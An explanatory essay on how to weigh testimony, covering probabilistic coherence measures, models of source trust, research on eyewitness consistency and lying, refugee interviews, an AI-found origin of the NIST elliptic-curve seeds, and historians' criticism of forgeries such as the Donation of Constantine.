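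The philosopher Lydia McGrew suggests looking at the coherence of the evidence rather than of the reports' contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her 2016 proposal is that a set of evidence coheres for a hypothesis if the evidence as a whole makes the hypothesis more probable and every item contributes to that increase. The hypothesis need not be that all the reports are true.

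This matters when conflicting reports support the same conclusion. Suppose one witness says the robber drove off in a black car and another says the car was navy blue. Their claims cannot both be true, so overlap and Shogenji's measure are both 0. But suppose also that the light was poor, and that each witness had a 45% chance of saying "black" and a 45% chance of saying "navy blue" if the car was dark, and a 5% chance of saying each if it was light. Each report is then nine times as likely if the car was dark as if it was light. If the witnesses were independent and the prior probability of a dark car was 0.2, the two reports together raise it to 0.95.

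Evidence that coheres in McGrew's sense always favours the hypothesis, but this is partly because her definition requires it to. Her proposal is a good description of how investigators combine evidence, but it is less useful to someone who hoped to use coherence as a substitute for knowing how the evidence bears on the hypothesis.

### How people judge coherence

In 2009 the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn studied how people evaluate several testimonies together, using Bayes' theorem as the standard. Hartmann and Trpin cite the experiment as evidence that people regularly use coherence in everyday reasoning, but they think the experimental results on coherence are too varied to determine how people ought to measure it.

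Koscholke and Jekel (2017), in *Probabilistic coherence measures*, turned test cases from the philosophical literature into short scenarios and asked participants how coherent they were. Roche's measure, which averages how probable some of the claims are given others, matched the answers best. This average is 0.73 for the first party and 0.43 for the second, so it ranks them in the order that Hartmann and Trpin consider clearly wrong. If people do judge this way, they may find two claims coherent because both are likely anyway, even when each makes the other less likely.

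### The asymmetry between failing and passing

A contradiction proves that at least one claim is false, but passing a consistency check proves nothing by itself. Claims that are all true always pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1 divided by the proportion of sets with at least one false claim that would also pass. A pass doubles the odds that every claim is true if half of those sets would pass, and leaves the odds unchanged if all of them would. A hearer who doesn't know this proportion cannot say how strongly a pass supports the claims.

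How much a contradiction should reduce a hearer's trust in the sources depends on how much the hearer trusted them before. In Olsson and Schubert's scenario, a contradiction between two witnesses lowers the probability that each is reliable from 0.8 to 0.44. If that probability starts at 0.2, it falls only to 0.17, because the hearer already expected the witnesses to be guessing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs, and cites a 2021 paper by McGrew on complications that arise with witnesses. One complication is that small discrepancies can be a sign that witnesses are independent. People who saw the same event often differ over details, while people who rehearsed a story together tend to agree on them.

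The earlier example of a witness who may copy another shows how large this effect can be. With a 50% chance of copying, the two reports raised the probability of the claim from 0.01 to 0.13. Suppose that a copied account matches the original in every detail 95% of the time, while two independent accounts match that closely 20% of the time, whether or not the main claim is true. If the accounts match in every detail, the probability of the main claim is only 0.10. If they differ over some minor detail, the probability is 0.34, even though at least one witness must be wrong about that detail.

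## Fit with what the hearer already believes

Even a hearer with only one source can compare its report with what they already believe. The philosopher David Hume (1748), in *Of Miracles*, defended this comparison as a rule for judging testimony. He argued that hearers should weigh how rare an event is against how often witnesses lie or make mistakes, both of which they learn from experience. The more unusual the event, the stronger the testimony needed to establish it. A miracle breaks a law of nature, which all past experience supports, so a hearer should believe in one only if it would be an even greater miracle for the testimony to be false.

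John Locke (1690), in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, had already told a story about where such reasoning can lead. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that in cold weather the water in Holland sometimes became so hard that people walked on it, and it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories until then, because he took him for a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

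Hume accepted this consequence. He wrote that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", and that it took very strong testimony to persuade him. In a note, he added that people in a hot country have never seen water in Russia in winter, so they cannot be sure what happens to it there. Hume used this to explain why frost is extraordinary rather than miraculous, but it also weakens his defence of the prince. If seeing only warm rivers gives someone little evidence about cold ones, the prior probability of ice was higher than the prince supposed.

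Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability, attacked Hume's rule in 1767. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, the odds against that number may be far longer than the odds against a misprint. Readers believe the newspaper anyway, and would believe it just as readily if the lottery had ten times as many tickets. Price concluded that improbability alone does not weaken testimony.

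### How an unreliable source chooses its claims

Whether an improbable claim deserves belief depends on how likely an unreliable source would be to make that particular claim. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out a model by Bovens and Hartmann that takes this into account. As in Olsson's two-witness scenario, h is the prior probability of the claim, r is the probability that the source is reliable (the hearer's trust in it), and a reliable source always reports the truth. The difference is that an unreliable source can have any fixed probability, a, of asserting the claim, instead of h. Then:

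belief after the report = h × (r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

trust after the report = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose the hearer's initial belief in the claim, h, is 0.01 and their initial trust in the source, r, is 0.8. In 10,000 such cases, the source is reliable in 8,000, and it asserts the claim in the 80 of those where the claim is true. If an unreliable source asserts the claim half the time, it does so in 1,000 of the other 2,000 cases, and the claim is true in only 10 of those 1,000. The hearer therefore receives the report in 1,080 cases. The claim is true in 90 of them, so belief rises only to 0.08. The source is reliable in 80 of them, so trust falls to 0.07.

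Now suppose that an unreliable source picks one of 100 equally likely claims at random, as someone inventing a lottery result might. It asserts this claim in only 20 of its 2,000 cases. The hearer receives the report 100 times, 80 of them from a reliable source. The hearer's belief in the claim rises to 0.80, and trust in the source stays at 0.80.

This is why Price was right about lotteries. Miracles are different because, as Hume pointed out, people enjoy surprise and wonder, so a dishonest or careless storyteller is much more likely to choose a marvel than a random event.

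In this model, trust rises when a is less than h and falls when a is greater than h. A source can therefore gain trust by telling hearers what they already think. If a is 0.5, a report of a claim the hearer considers 90% probable raises trust from 0.80 to 0.88. But this increase is a mistake if unreliable sources try to please their hearers, as forgers do when they write what their readers hope to find. If an unreliable source is certain to make that report, trust should fall from 0.80 to 0.78.

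### True surprises from good sources

The hearer whose belief rose only to 0.08 calculated correctly, since 990 of the 1,080 reports were false. But the same reasoning will lead the hearer to reject surprising true reports from a reliable source along with invented ones from other people. The hearer will also trust that source less on unrelated matters. If its next report is about one with a prior probability of 0.5, the hearer's belief in it will rise to only 0.54, whereas before the surprise it would have risen to 0.90.

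People do seem to revise their trust in this way. Collins (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship*, found that people judge a source's reliability partly by how expected its claim is, and give a message more weight the more reliable its source seems. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, participants initially lowered their trust in a source that asserted an unlikely hypothesis, as Bovens and Hartmann's model implies they should.

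Other sources can undo the damage. The table applies the model to independent sources that all assert the claim, each with a prior trust of 0.8 and a = 0.5.

| Independent sources that assert the claim | Belief in the claim | Trust in each source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

A source that is alone in knowing something surprising has no such help.

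### Simulations of hearers who revise their trust

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated hearers who each received ten reports, one at a time, from a source of unknown quality. All ten reports were about whether a single hypothesis was true. The source's accuracy and the base rate (how often the hypothesis was true) each ranged from 0% to 100%. All the hearers initially expected the source to be right about two times in three. Some used a model that Olsson published in 2011 to revise both their belief and their trust after every report, while others never changed their trust. The researchers ran each combination 1,000 times and measured the squared difference between the hearer's final belief and the truth.

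When hearers started 50% sure of the hypothesis, revising their trust made little difference. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call these results "disastrous" and note that when the source was better than chance, hearers who revised their trust did slightly worse than those who didn't. Neither group could recognise a source that was usually wrong. A hearer who starts with mild trust in such a source comes to believe its false reports, and then trusts it more because its reports match those beliefs.

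Hearers who knew the base rate and used it as their prior coped better with sources that were usually wrong. But if the source was very reliable and the hypothesis was almost always or almost never true, hearers who revised their trust in the source did worse than those who kept it fixed. They even did worse than when they didn't know the base rate. Merdes and colleagues explain that these hearers' expectations influenced them so strongly that they virtually ignored the reports.

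Suppose, in Olsson's model, that a true hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.01 and a perfect source reports it ten times. A hearer whose trust in the source stays at two-thirds doubles the odds after each report and ends up 91% sure. If the hearer instead starts at two-thirds but revises their trust, the first report raises their belief to 0.02 and lowers their trust to about 0.50. A report from a source trusted at 0.50 is no evidence either way, so the second report leaves belief at 0.02, but it lowers trust to 0.41. The hearer now thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so each further true report lowers their belief. After ten reports, their belief is below 1 in 10,000.

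Part of the problem is that the hearer revises one step at a time, using a belief to judge the source and then using that judgement to revise the same belief. A hearer who weighed all ten reports together, starting from their original uncertainty about the source, would find the reports 11 times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false, and would end with a belief of 0.10. But this requires remembering every report and reassessing them all whenever a new one arrives.

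Average accuracy can hide the errors that come from ignoring surprising reports. If 1 hypothesis in 100 is true, a hearer who ignores every report and always gives a probability of 0.01 has an average squared error of only 0.01. Nearly all of that error comes from the one true hypothesis.

Von Sydow and colleagues also simulated groups of 50 hearers who could share their beliefs. Communication often helped, but when hearers revised their trust, some groups split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs. Hearers could come to see the other camp as so unreliable that its reports counted as evidence for their own view. The simulated hearers had no loyalties or interests, so motivated reasoning cannot explain the split.

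A hearer can avoid this loop by judging the source on its past record, as doctors can judge a pregnancy test by comparing its results with later births. But this works only if the hearer finds out which of the source's earlier claims were true.

### Scientists and the cause of ulcers

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler tested advanced science students and surveyed working scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both the students and the scientists rated studies that agreed with their beliefs as better research than studies that disagreed. The effect was larger for general judgements, such as the quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

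Koehler thought that judging a study's quality partly by its result might be defensible in Bayesian terms. If a theory has strong support, a study that contradicts it is more likely than usual to contain a mistake. But a scientist can easily count the same belief twice, first by rating the study lower because its result is improbable, and then by treating the low rating as a separate reason to doubt the result.

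In the early 1980s, gastroenterologists encountered a finding that was surprising but true. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of stomach lining in 1979. In 1982 he and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, studied 100 patients and found the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. Most specialists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there and blamed ulcers on excess acid and stress. When Marshall submitted the findings to a meeting of Australian gastroenterologists in 1983, the organisers rejected his paper, although they accepted 56 of the 67 submissions.

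Some of the doubt was reasonable. The bacteria might have infected tissue that was already damaged, and many people carry them without ever having an ulcer. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach lining, but not an ulcer. Thagard later argued that his theory of explanatory coherence could account for both the early rejection of the bacterial explanation and its later acceptance.

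Treatment trials provided much stronger evidence. Hentschel and colleagues (1993) gave 104 patients with recurring duodenal ulcers a drug that reduces stomach acid, and also gave about half of them antibiotics. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 8% of the patients who received antibiotics and 86% of those who did not. In 1994, an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

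The specialists' belief that bacteria could not live in the stomach had weaker support than they thought. An American study in 1954 had found no such bacteria in more than 1,000 patients, but it used a stain that shows them poorly. Like the king of Siam, the specialists had a lot of experience that did not bear on the question. Still, people remember the surprising theories that turned out to be true, and doctors who had believed every new theory of ulcers would have been wrong far more often than Marshall's critics were.

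### The gap in knowledge between source and hearer

The more a source knows that the hearer doesn't, the more of its true claims will surprise the hearer. Suppose a source and a hearer answer the same yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often the source is right when they disagree.

| Source's accuracy | Hearer is right 95% of the time | Hearer is right 70% of the time | Hearer is right 50% of the time |
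|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 32% | 79% | 90% |
| 99% | 84% | 98% | 99% |

A hearer who is right 95% of the time should usually trust their own answer over that of a source that is right 70% of the time. But if a hearer who is right 70% of the time rejects every answer they disagree with from a source that is right 99% of the time, they reject 30% of the source's true answers, and 98% of the answers they reject are true.

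Agreement is also a poor way to tell which source is more accurate. A perfect source agrees with this hearer 70% of the time, and a source with 90% accuracy agrees 66% of the time. A source that repeats the hearer's own opinions agrees every time, so the hearer would rank it above the perfect one.

A hearer who knows little about a subject also struggles to estimate what an unreliable source would say. A specialist may know which false claims are common in the field and can be especially suspicious of those. An outsider may find a common mistake and an important discovery equally surprising.

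### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI system made a surprising claim that people could check without relying on their expectations. Many websites create digital signatures using mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The US standards agency NIST published a set of these curves in 2000, each derived from a long number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that this fear was not unreasonable, since the NSA had put a backdoor in a random number generator.

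The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, who worked for the NSA, had made the seeds by running a joke sentence through a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random. In a recollection quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). According to the notes to an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023), serious doubts would end once someone found "an intelligible English string" that produced the seeds.

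Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the theory about a sentence. In under 30 minutes, Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started with the current time.

This contradicted the recollection that searchers had relied on, so anyone who judged it by its fit with that recollection would have found it less credible. Valsorda instead wrote his own program to reproduce the seeds. If the generator starts with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, for example, the 1,842nd number it produces is the published seed of the curve P-256.

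Chance cannot plausibly explain this match. A seed has 160 bits, but drand48 has only 48 bits of internal state, so it can produce at most 2<sup>48</sup> of the 2<sup>160</sup> possible seeds. If the P-256 seed had come from a hashed sentence, the probability that drand48 could produce it would be at most about 1 in 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>, which would convince even someone who had given Claude's answer a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. This was an external check, because NIST had published the seeds long before Claude existed.

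The explanation is incomplete, because the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published and Valsorda found no good reason for the missing ones. This would count against the explanation in a test of explanatory coherence, but it matters little beside exact matches with the published seeds. The discovery limits how far the NSA could have manipulated the curves, though it does not prove that they are secure. Valsorda calculates that choosing among possible starting times in 1997 and 1998 would have given the agency barely 30 bits of freedom, while the attack that critics had described relied on 70.

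## Whether consistent witnesses are accurate witnesses

Psychologists can measure how well consistency predicts accuracy, because they can film or stage a crime, interview people about it twice and compare both accounts with what happened. Courts seldom have such a record, so they rely heavily on consistency. A standard instruction in US federal courts tells jurors to consider whether a witness has said anything inconsistent with their testimony. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013) quotes a lawyers' handbook on what to do "if you find a true inconsistency, or if you can manufacture one".

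*Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness* (Berman, Narby and Cutler, 1995) reports an experiment in which mock jurors who watched a witness give inconsistent testimony considered the witness less credible and the defendant less culpable. Inconsistencies about central details also led to fewer convictions.

Consistency also seems to affect the outcomes of real cases. *Inconsistencies in Children's Accounts* (2025), a bibliography by the National Children's Advocacy Center, summarises a 2024 study by Martschuk and colleagues of 56 Australian prosecution files on child sexual abuse. Where the files recorded concerns about a complainant's consistency, 82% of cases were discontinued or ended in acquittal. Where lawyers regarded the complainant as largely consistent, 78% ended in conviction. These figures do not measure whether the complainants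 were accurate. In another study in the bibliography, by Pichler and colleagues (2021), inconsistencies came up in the cross-examination of 94.5% of 73 complainants, so lawyers who look for them will nearly always find some.

Part of the reason is that "inconsistency" covers several things. A witness who describes a robber as clean-shaven and later as bearded has contradicted himself. But lawyers also attack witnesses for omitting a detail they gave earlier, or for adding one they had not mentioned before, which psychologists call reminiscence. Neither is a logical inconsistency, since both accounts could be true.

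### Repeated, omitted, added and contradicted details

Gilbert and Fisher (2006), in *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, interviewed people twice about a video of a mock crime. On average, witnesses repeated 20.4 details, dropped 9.2 and added 8.4, and 98% of them added at least two. Gilbert (2004), in a thesis with the same title, found that people added more when the second interview used different cues from the first, since a new question can help them recall something the old one did not.

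Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, compared witnesses' actual performance with detectives' expectations. They showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of a wallet theft and collected a written statement from each the same day and another a week later. They also showed the film to 81 Dutch detectives, who had interviewed witnesses for 13 years on average, and asked them to estimate how accurate the students had been.

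| What the witness did with the detail | Accuracy in Gilbert and Fisher | Accuracy in Krix and colleagues | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it both times | 95% | 92% | 55% |
| Gave it only the first time | 93% | 86% | 38% |
| Gave it only the second time | 87% | 86% | 29% |
| Contradicted it | 49% | 40% | 25% |

Gilbert and Fisher's accuracy figure for contradictions averages the two conflicting answers. At most one of them can be true, so the average cannot exceed 50%, and a figure of 49% means that one of the two was nearly always right. Krix and colleagues scored only the second answer, which was wrong more than half the time.

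In the second statements that Krix and colleagues collected, a false detail was about ten times as likely as a true one to contradict something in the first statement. Repetition was much weaker evidence of truth than contradiction was of error. A true detail was less than twice as likely as a false one to be repeated from the first statement, partly because witnesses repeated most of what they said, right or wrong. The fact that a detail was new in the second statement was hardly evidence for or against it.

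The detectives thought added details were about as unreliable as contradictions. Nearly half said new details come from outside influences, such as the press, other witnesses or the police. The experiment kept such influences to a minimum, so it can't show that they are rare in real investigations. But the detectives were also wrong about how often witnesses contradict themselves. Contradictions made up 3.4% of the details in the second statements. Detectives who had just attended lessons on interviewing witnesses guessed 30%, and the others guessed 19%.

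Added details were less accurate in some other experiments. Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, had 77 students memorise 60 pictures and another 150 memorise 40 objects on a table, then tested their recall several times within about half an hour. Items that students recalled on both of the first two tests were right about 90% of the time. Items that they added or dropped on the second test were right about 70% of the time, give or take a few points. An addition was some reason for doubt, but no more than an omission was. Lawyers tend to treat additions more harshly, since people expect witnesses to forget.

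### What a contradiction says about the rest of the testimony

A lawyer who catches a witness in a contradiction usually wants the jury to doubt the rest of the testimony. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell (2009), in *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony*, contrast this courtroom view with a cognitive view from the psychology of memory. On the courtroom view, memories fade, so a witness whose story changes has a poor memory or has picked up information elsewhere, and all of the testimony is suspect. On the cognitive view, people notice and remember the parts of a crime more or less separately. A witness may have seen the gun clearly and the robber's face poorly, so a mistake about the robber's beard reveals little about whether the description of the gun is right.

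In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999) tested whether consistent witnesses are more accurate, using a film of a robbery, two interviews two weeks apart, and four interview formats. They measured consistency both by direct contradictions and by how far the two accounts agreed. No single measure explained more than 10% of the variation in overall accuracy, so no correlation was stronger than about 0.32. They also scored accuracy separately for the offender's appearance and actions, the bystanders' appearance and actions, and the objects in the scene. Accuracy in one of these five categories did not predict accuracy in the others.

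Later experiments gave similar results. Fisher, Vrij and Leins put most correlations between contradictions and inaccuracy, in this study and several others, at 0 to 0.35. It made no difference whether the contradictions concerned important or minor aspects of the crime, though Berman's mock jurors were less willing to convict when the contradictions concerned central aspects.

Krix and colleagues found a stronger link, with a correlation of −0.50 between the number of contradictions and overall accuracy. Some of this is automatic, because overall accuracy includes the contradicted details, which are often wrong. When the researchers left those details out, the correlation weakened to −0.32. If contradictions and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the witness with fewer contradictions would be more accurate on the remaining details in about 60% of pairs. The difference would usually be small.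 Even with the contradicted details included, a witness with one standard deviation more contradictions than average was only about 2.4 percentage points less accurate. The number of added details had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

Stanley and Benjamin's results fit the courtroom view better. People who dropped and added more items were less accurate even about the items they recalled both times. The correlation was −0.55, or −0.25 without a few extreme cases. Stanley and Benjamin suggest that people differ in how sure they need to be before they report a memory. Someone who reports faint memories will make more mistakes and change their answers more, because a faint memory may come to mind on one occasion and not on the next. Krix and colleagues told their witnesses not to guess, which may have reduced these differences.

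Remembering a list of objects is very different from remembering a robbery, but the two sets of results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. A witness who often contradicts themselves is probably a little less reliable about other things, so it goes too far to call the parts of a memory independent. But the effect is much too small to justify discarding the rest of the testimony because of one contradiction.

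### Differences between witnesses

Two people who saw the same event often mention different things. In another study summarised by the National Children's Advocacy Center, Deck and colleagues (2023) took pairs of children through a science event and interviewed them separately on two occasions. Between 32% and 55% of the details came from only one child of the pair. According to Criminal Legal News, earlier studies had found paired children about 66% consistent, but those studies asked focused questions, which steer both children towards the same details. So if one witness mentions a red hat and the other does not, the omission is weak evidence that there was no red hat, especially when the interviewer asked only for a general account.

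Agreement can still help to identify the better witnesses. Waubert de Puisseau, Aßfalg and colleagues (2012) showed people videos that contained different amounts of information about an event, then asked them the same questions. Because people who are guessing agree less often, the researchers could use the pattern of agreement to estimate how much each person knew. The estimates closely matched how much each video had shown. In groups of 4 to 15, giving the better witnesses more weight also reconstructed the event more accurately than a majority vote. As with Lewis's witnesses, the method depends on the witnesses not having influenced or misled one another.

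### Liars who repeat and truth-tellers who reconstruct

Courts and police treat inconsistency as a sign of lying as well as of honest error. In a survey by the Swedish psychologists Leif Strömwall and Pär Anders Granhag, 82% of police officers, 72% of prosecutors and 74% of judges said that truthful people tell more consistent stories than liars. Researchers are much less sure. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reports agreement among researchers that nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal cue to deception that people can detect. *The devil is in the detail* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier research as showing that truth-tellers are no more consistent than liars over several interviews.

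Granhag and Strömwall had proposed an explanation in 1999, the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Liars know that people treat inconsistency as a sign of lying, so they memorise their story and repeat it. Truth-tellers expect people to believe them, so they prepare less and reconstruct the event from memory each time someone asks, which makes their accounts vary. If this is right, liars should be at least as consistent as truth-tellers.

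Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag (2014), in *The inconsistent suspect*, reviewed the experiments and found that adults who lied in ordinary face-to-face interviews were mostly as consistent as truth-tellers or more so. In one experiment, people watched a staged violent incident and gave three interviews over 11 days. Half of them lied to protect the attackers. None of the statements analysed, true or false, contained a direct contradiction. In another experiment, 11-year-olds who had only imagined a magic show gave more consistent accounts of it than children who had seen one. Adults in six pairs who invented a trip to the zoo also agreed with their partners more than adults in six pairs who had gone.

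The review reports diagnostic values, which are likelihood ratios. For consistency as a sign of truth-telling, they ranged from 0.5, in the zoo experiment, to 2.0. If a hearer initially thought a pair equally likely to be lying or telling the truth, a ratio of 0.5 would lower the probability of truth to 33%, and a ratio of 2.0 would raise it to 67%. A hearer who does not know which ratio applies learns very little from consistency.

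Inconsistency did better as a sign of lying, with ratios of 4.0 to 8.4 in some experiments. But these experiments either used an automated interview or made the task harder, for example by asking people to describe their route in reverse order. By comparison, the reviewers put the diagnostic value of a properly conducted eyewitness identification at around 15.

### Questions that liars do not expect

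Rehearsal helps liars only with the questions they have rehearsed. In an experiment that Fisher, Vrij and Leins describe, people waited five minutes before an interview about a visit to a campus bookshop and could rate cartoons while they waited. Those who were going to lie about the visit rated fewer cartoons than those who had gone, and were more likely to report rehearsing.

Interviewers can test for a rehearsed story by asking about something that a truthful person would have seen but a liar is unlikely to have prepared. In a 2009 study by Aldert Vrij and colleagues, some pairs had lunch together at a restaurant, while others only pretended they had. The lying pairs agreed with each other as well as the truthful ones did about what they had done there, but they contradicted each other more than the truthful pairs did when asked where they had sat in relation to the front door or who had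 finished eating first.

Changing how people answer has a similar effect. Leins, Fisher and Vrij asked people twice about the objects in a room. Truth-tellers were consistent whether they described the room twice or described it once and sketched it once, because they could use the same memory both times. Liars were much less consistent when they had to switch formats, because remembering that they had said "to the left of the radio" didn't help them much in drawing the rest of the room.

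Vredeveldt and colleagues describe the differences that unanticipated questions produce between liars and truth-tellers as small to medium. By the usual definitions of those terms, and assuming normal distributions, this means an AUROC of about 0.56 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Liars can also adapt to these questions. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* concludes that their countermeasures sometimes fail and sometimes succeed but reduce another kind of consistency, so interviewers should consider all the kinds together.

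Comparing a suspect's story with independent evidence works better, and holding that evidence back at first makes it harder for the suspect to fit a story to it. Suppose the police have found the suspect's fingerprints on a briefcase in a shop. If they mention this at once, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for touching it. If they first ask what the suspect did in the shop, the suspect may deny going near the briefcase. In experiments where interviewers revealed their evidence gradually, from vague to specific, the differences between liars and truth-tellers were all large (an AUROC above about 0.71). In a 2006 study, police recruits trained to hold back evidence correctly judged 85% of suspects, compared with 56% for untrained recruits.

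Most of the liars in these studies were students told by an experimenter to lie about trivial matters, and they had little to lose. Vredeveldt and colleagues admit, with what they call a little exaggeration, that the results may reflect "a game played by relatively intelligent students". Even a perfect test of this kind would detect lies but not honest mistakes, because someone who sincerely remembers the wrong man can still describe where he stood and sketch the room.

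### Refugees' repeated accounts

Asylum officials often have little evidence except what the applicant tells them, sometimes in several interviews months or years apart. *Untested assumptions* (2015) cites a study in which the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board was to look for contradictions between these accounts. British guidelines at the start of the 2000s allowed officials to count discrepancies and new claims of mistreatment against an applicant's credibility.

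Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, tested the assumption behind this on 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in Britain. All had received permission to stay through a United Nations group programme, so they hadn't needed to tell a story to get it and had no obvious reason to lie. Each answered 15 questions about a traumatic event and 15 about an ordinary one, then did so again 3 to 32 weeks later. The researchers divided the number of new or different details in the second account by the number of details in the first. The average was 0.32, and individuals ranged from 0.01 to 0.65. One man said at one interview that military police had "slapped around" his group, and at the other that they had been "badly beaten".

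All 39 refugees had at least one discrepancy. If truthful people almost always produce one, liars cannot produce one more often, so a single discrepancy is no evidence of lying. Many discrepancies might be evidence, but the study had no comparison group of people with invented stories, so it provides only half of the likelihood ratio an official would need.

The refugees' discrepancies were more common in details they considered peripheral. Many also said they had lived through several similar events, which made them hard to tell apart. Rubínová, Blank and colleagues (2022) found the same difficulty in *Repeated recall of repeated events*, a reanalysis of five studies of memory for repeated experiences. People often attached details to the wrong occasion and changed parts of their account when they told it again, though they did better on the first and last occasions than on those in between.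 *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* (2021), a review of medical and legal statements, describes a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who told clinicians about her traumatic experiences as if they had all happened within a few months, while her affidavit spread them over several years.

Among the refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, the discrepancy rate rose with the time between interviews (a correlation of 0.70), but it did not rise among the others. Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted this difference and acknowledge that it could be due to chance, in a group of only about 20 people. If the difference is real, an office that rejects inconsistent applicants will be more likely to reject traumatised ones the longer it waits between interviews.

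## How historians test documents, and how forgeries pass

A historian cannot question a dead author. In *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), Langlois and Seignobos compare the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from his laboratory assistant's report. They divide the judging of documents into two stages. In external criticism, the historian establishes who made a document, when and where, and whether the surviving text is what the author wrote. This includes examining the document's physical material and its provenance, meaning where it came from and who has held it since. In internal criticism, the historian works out what the author meant, whether he believed it and whether he was in a position to know.

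An authentic document can still be wrong. Langlois and Seignobos say that nearly every official report of a meeting contains some small falsehood about the hour, the place or who attended, because the writer had to follow a set form. They also warn against judging by tone, since a habitual liar may sound more sincere than an honest person who is unsure. Abundant detail may show only that the author is imaginative.

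Writers draw the line between external and internal criticism in different places. Langlois and Seignobos count studying a document's language as external criticism, because it helps to establish who wrote the document. Christopher Coleman, who translated a famous exposure of a forgery, calls the same study internal criticism. Utrecht University's *Source Criticism*, a current guide for students, treats authenticity as an external question and the value of the information as an internal one.

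Comparing a deed's Latin with the Latin of its supposed date is an external check, because the forger had no influence on how people wrote in that century. This is true whichever kind of criticism the comparison counts as, since neither stage is the same thing as an external check.

### Copied errors and independent facts

Agreement between documents, as between witnesses, means little if one copied another. Suppose twenty manuscripts survive of a text whose original is lost, and eighteen have one version of a sentence while two have another. If seventeen of the eighteen were copied from the eighteenth, together they provide no more evidence for their version than that one manuscript does. Langlois and Seignobos detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two accurate accounts may agree because both are right, but scribes working separately from a correct text will not all make the same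 errors in the same places.

Langlois and Seignobos also explain that agreement with known facts establishes that a document is genuine only if the historian knows those facts from sources that a forger could not have used.

### The Donation of Constantine

In the Donation of Constantine, the Roman emperor recounts how Sylvester, the bishop of Rome, cured him of leprosy. He grants Sylvester and his successors Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Coleman thinks someone forged the document in the papal chancery, probably between 757 and 767. Fried's *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2007) instead places the forgery in the Frankish kingdom in the ninth century. At least ten popes cited the document, and almost everyone accepted it until the fifteenth century.

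The forger made the Donation of Constantine easy to accept. The legend of Constantine's leprosy and baptism had circulated in Rome since the late sixth century, so readers already knew most of the story. If Coleman's dating is right, the popes were also taking over the emperor's powers in Italy when the Donation was written, and it gave them a legal basis for what they were already doing.

Lorenzo Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1440, translated by Coleman in 1922) convinced most people that the Donation was forged, though Nicholas of Cusa had argued against it some seven years earlier. Valla had an obvious motive to attack it, because he was secretary to Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope over Italian territory. But readers could check his main arguments without trusting him.

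Valla first asked what had become of Sylvester's empire. Historians knew the names of Roman officials from centuries earlier, yet nobody could name a governor Sylvester had appointed, a war he had fought or the person who had taken his provinces away. This silence is strong evidence against the transfer because the event would have been so conspicuous. Silence about the gift of a farm would be almost no evidence that the gift never happened. If surviving records had a 99% chance of mentioning a real transfer of half the empire, finding no mention divides the odds that it happened by 100.

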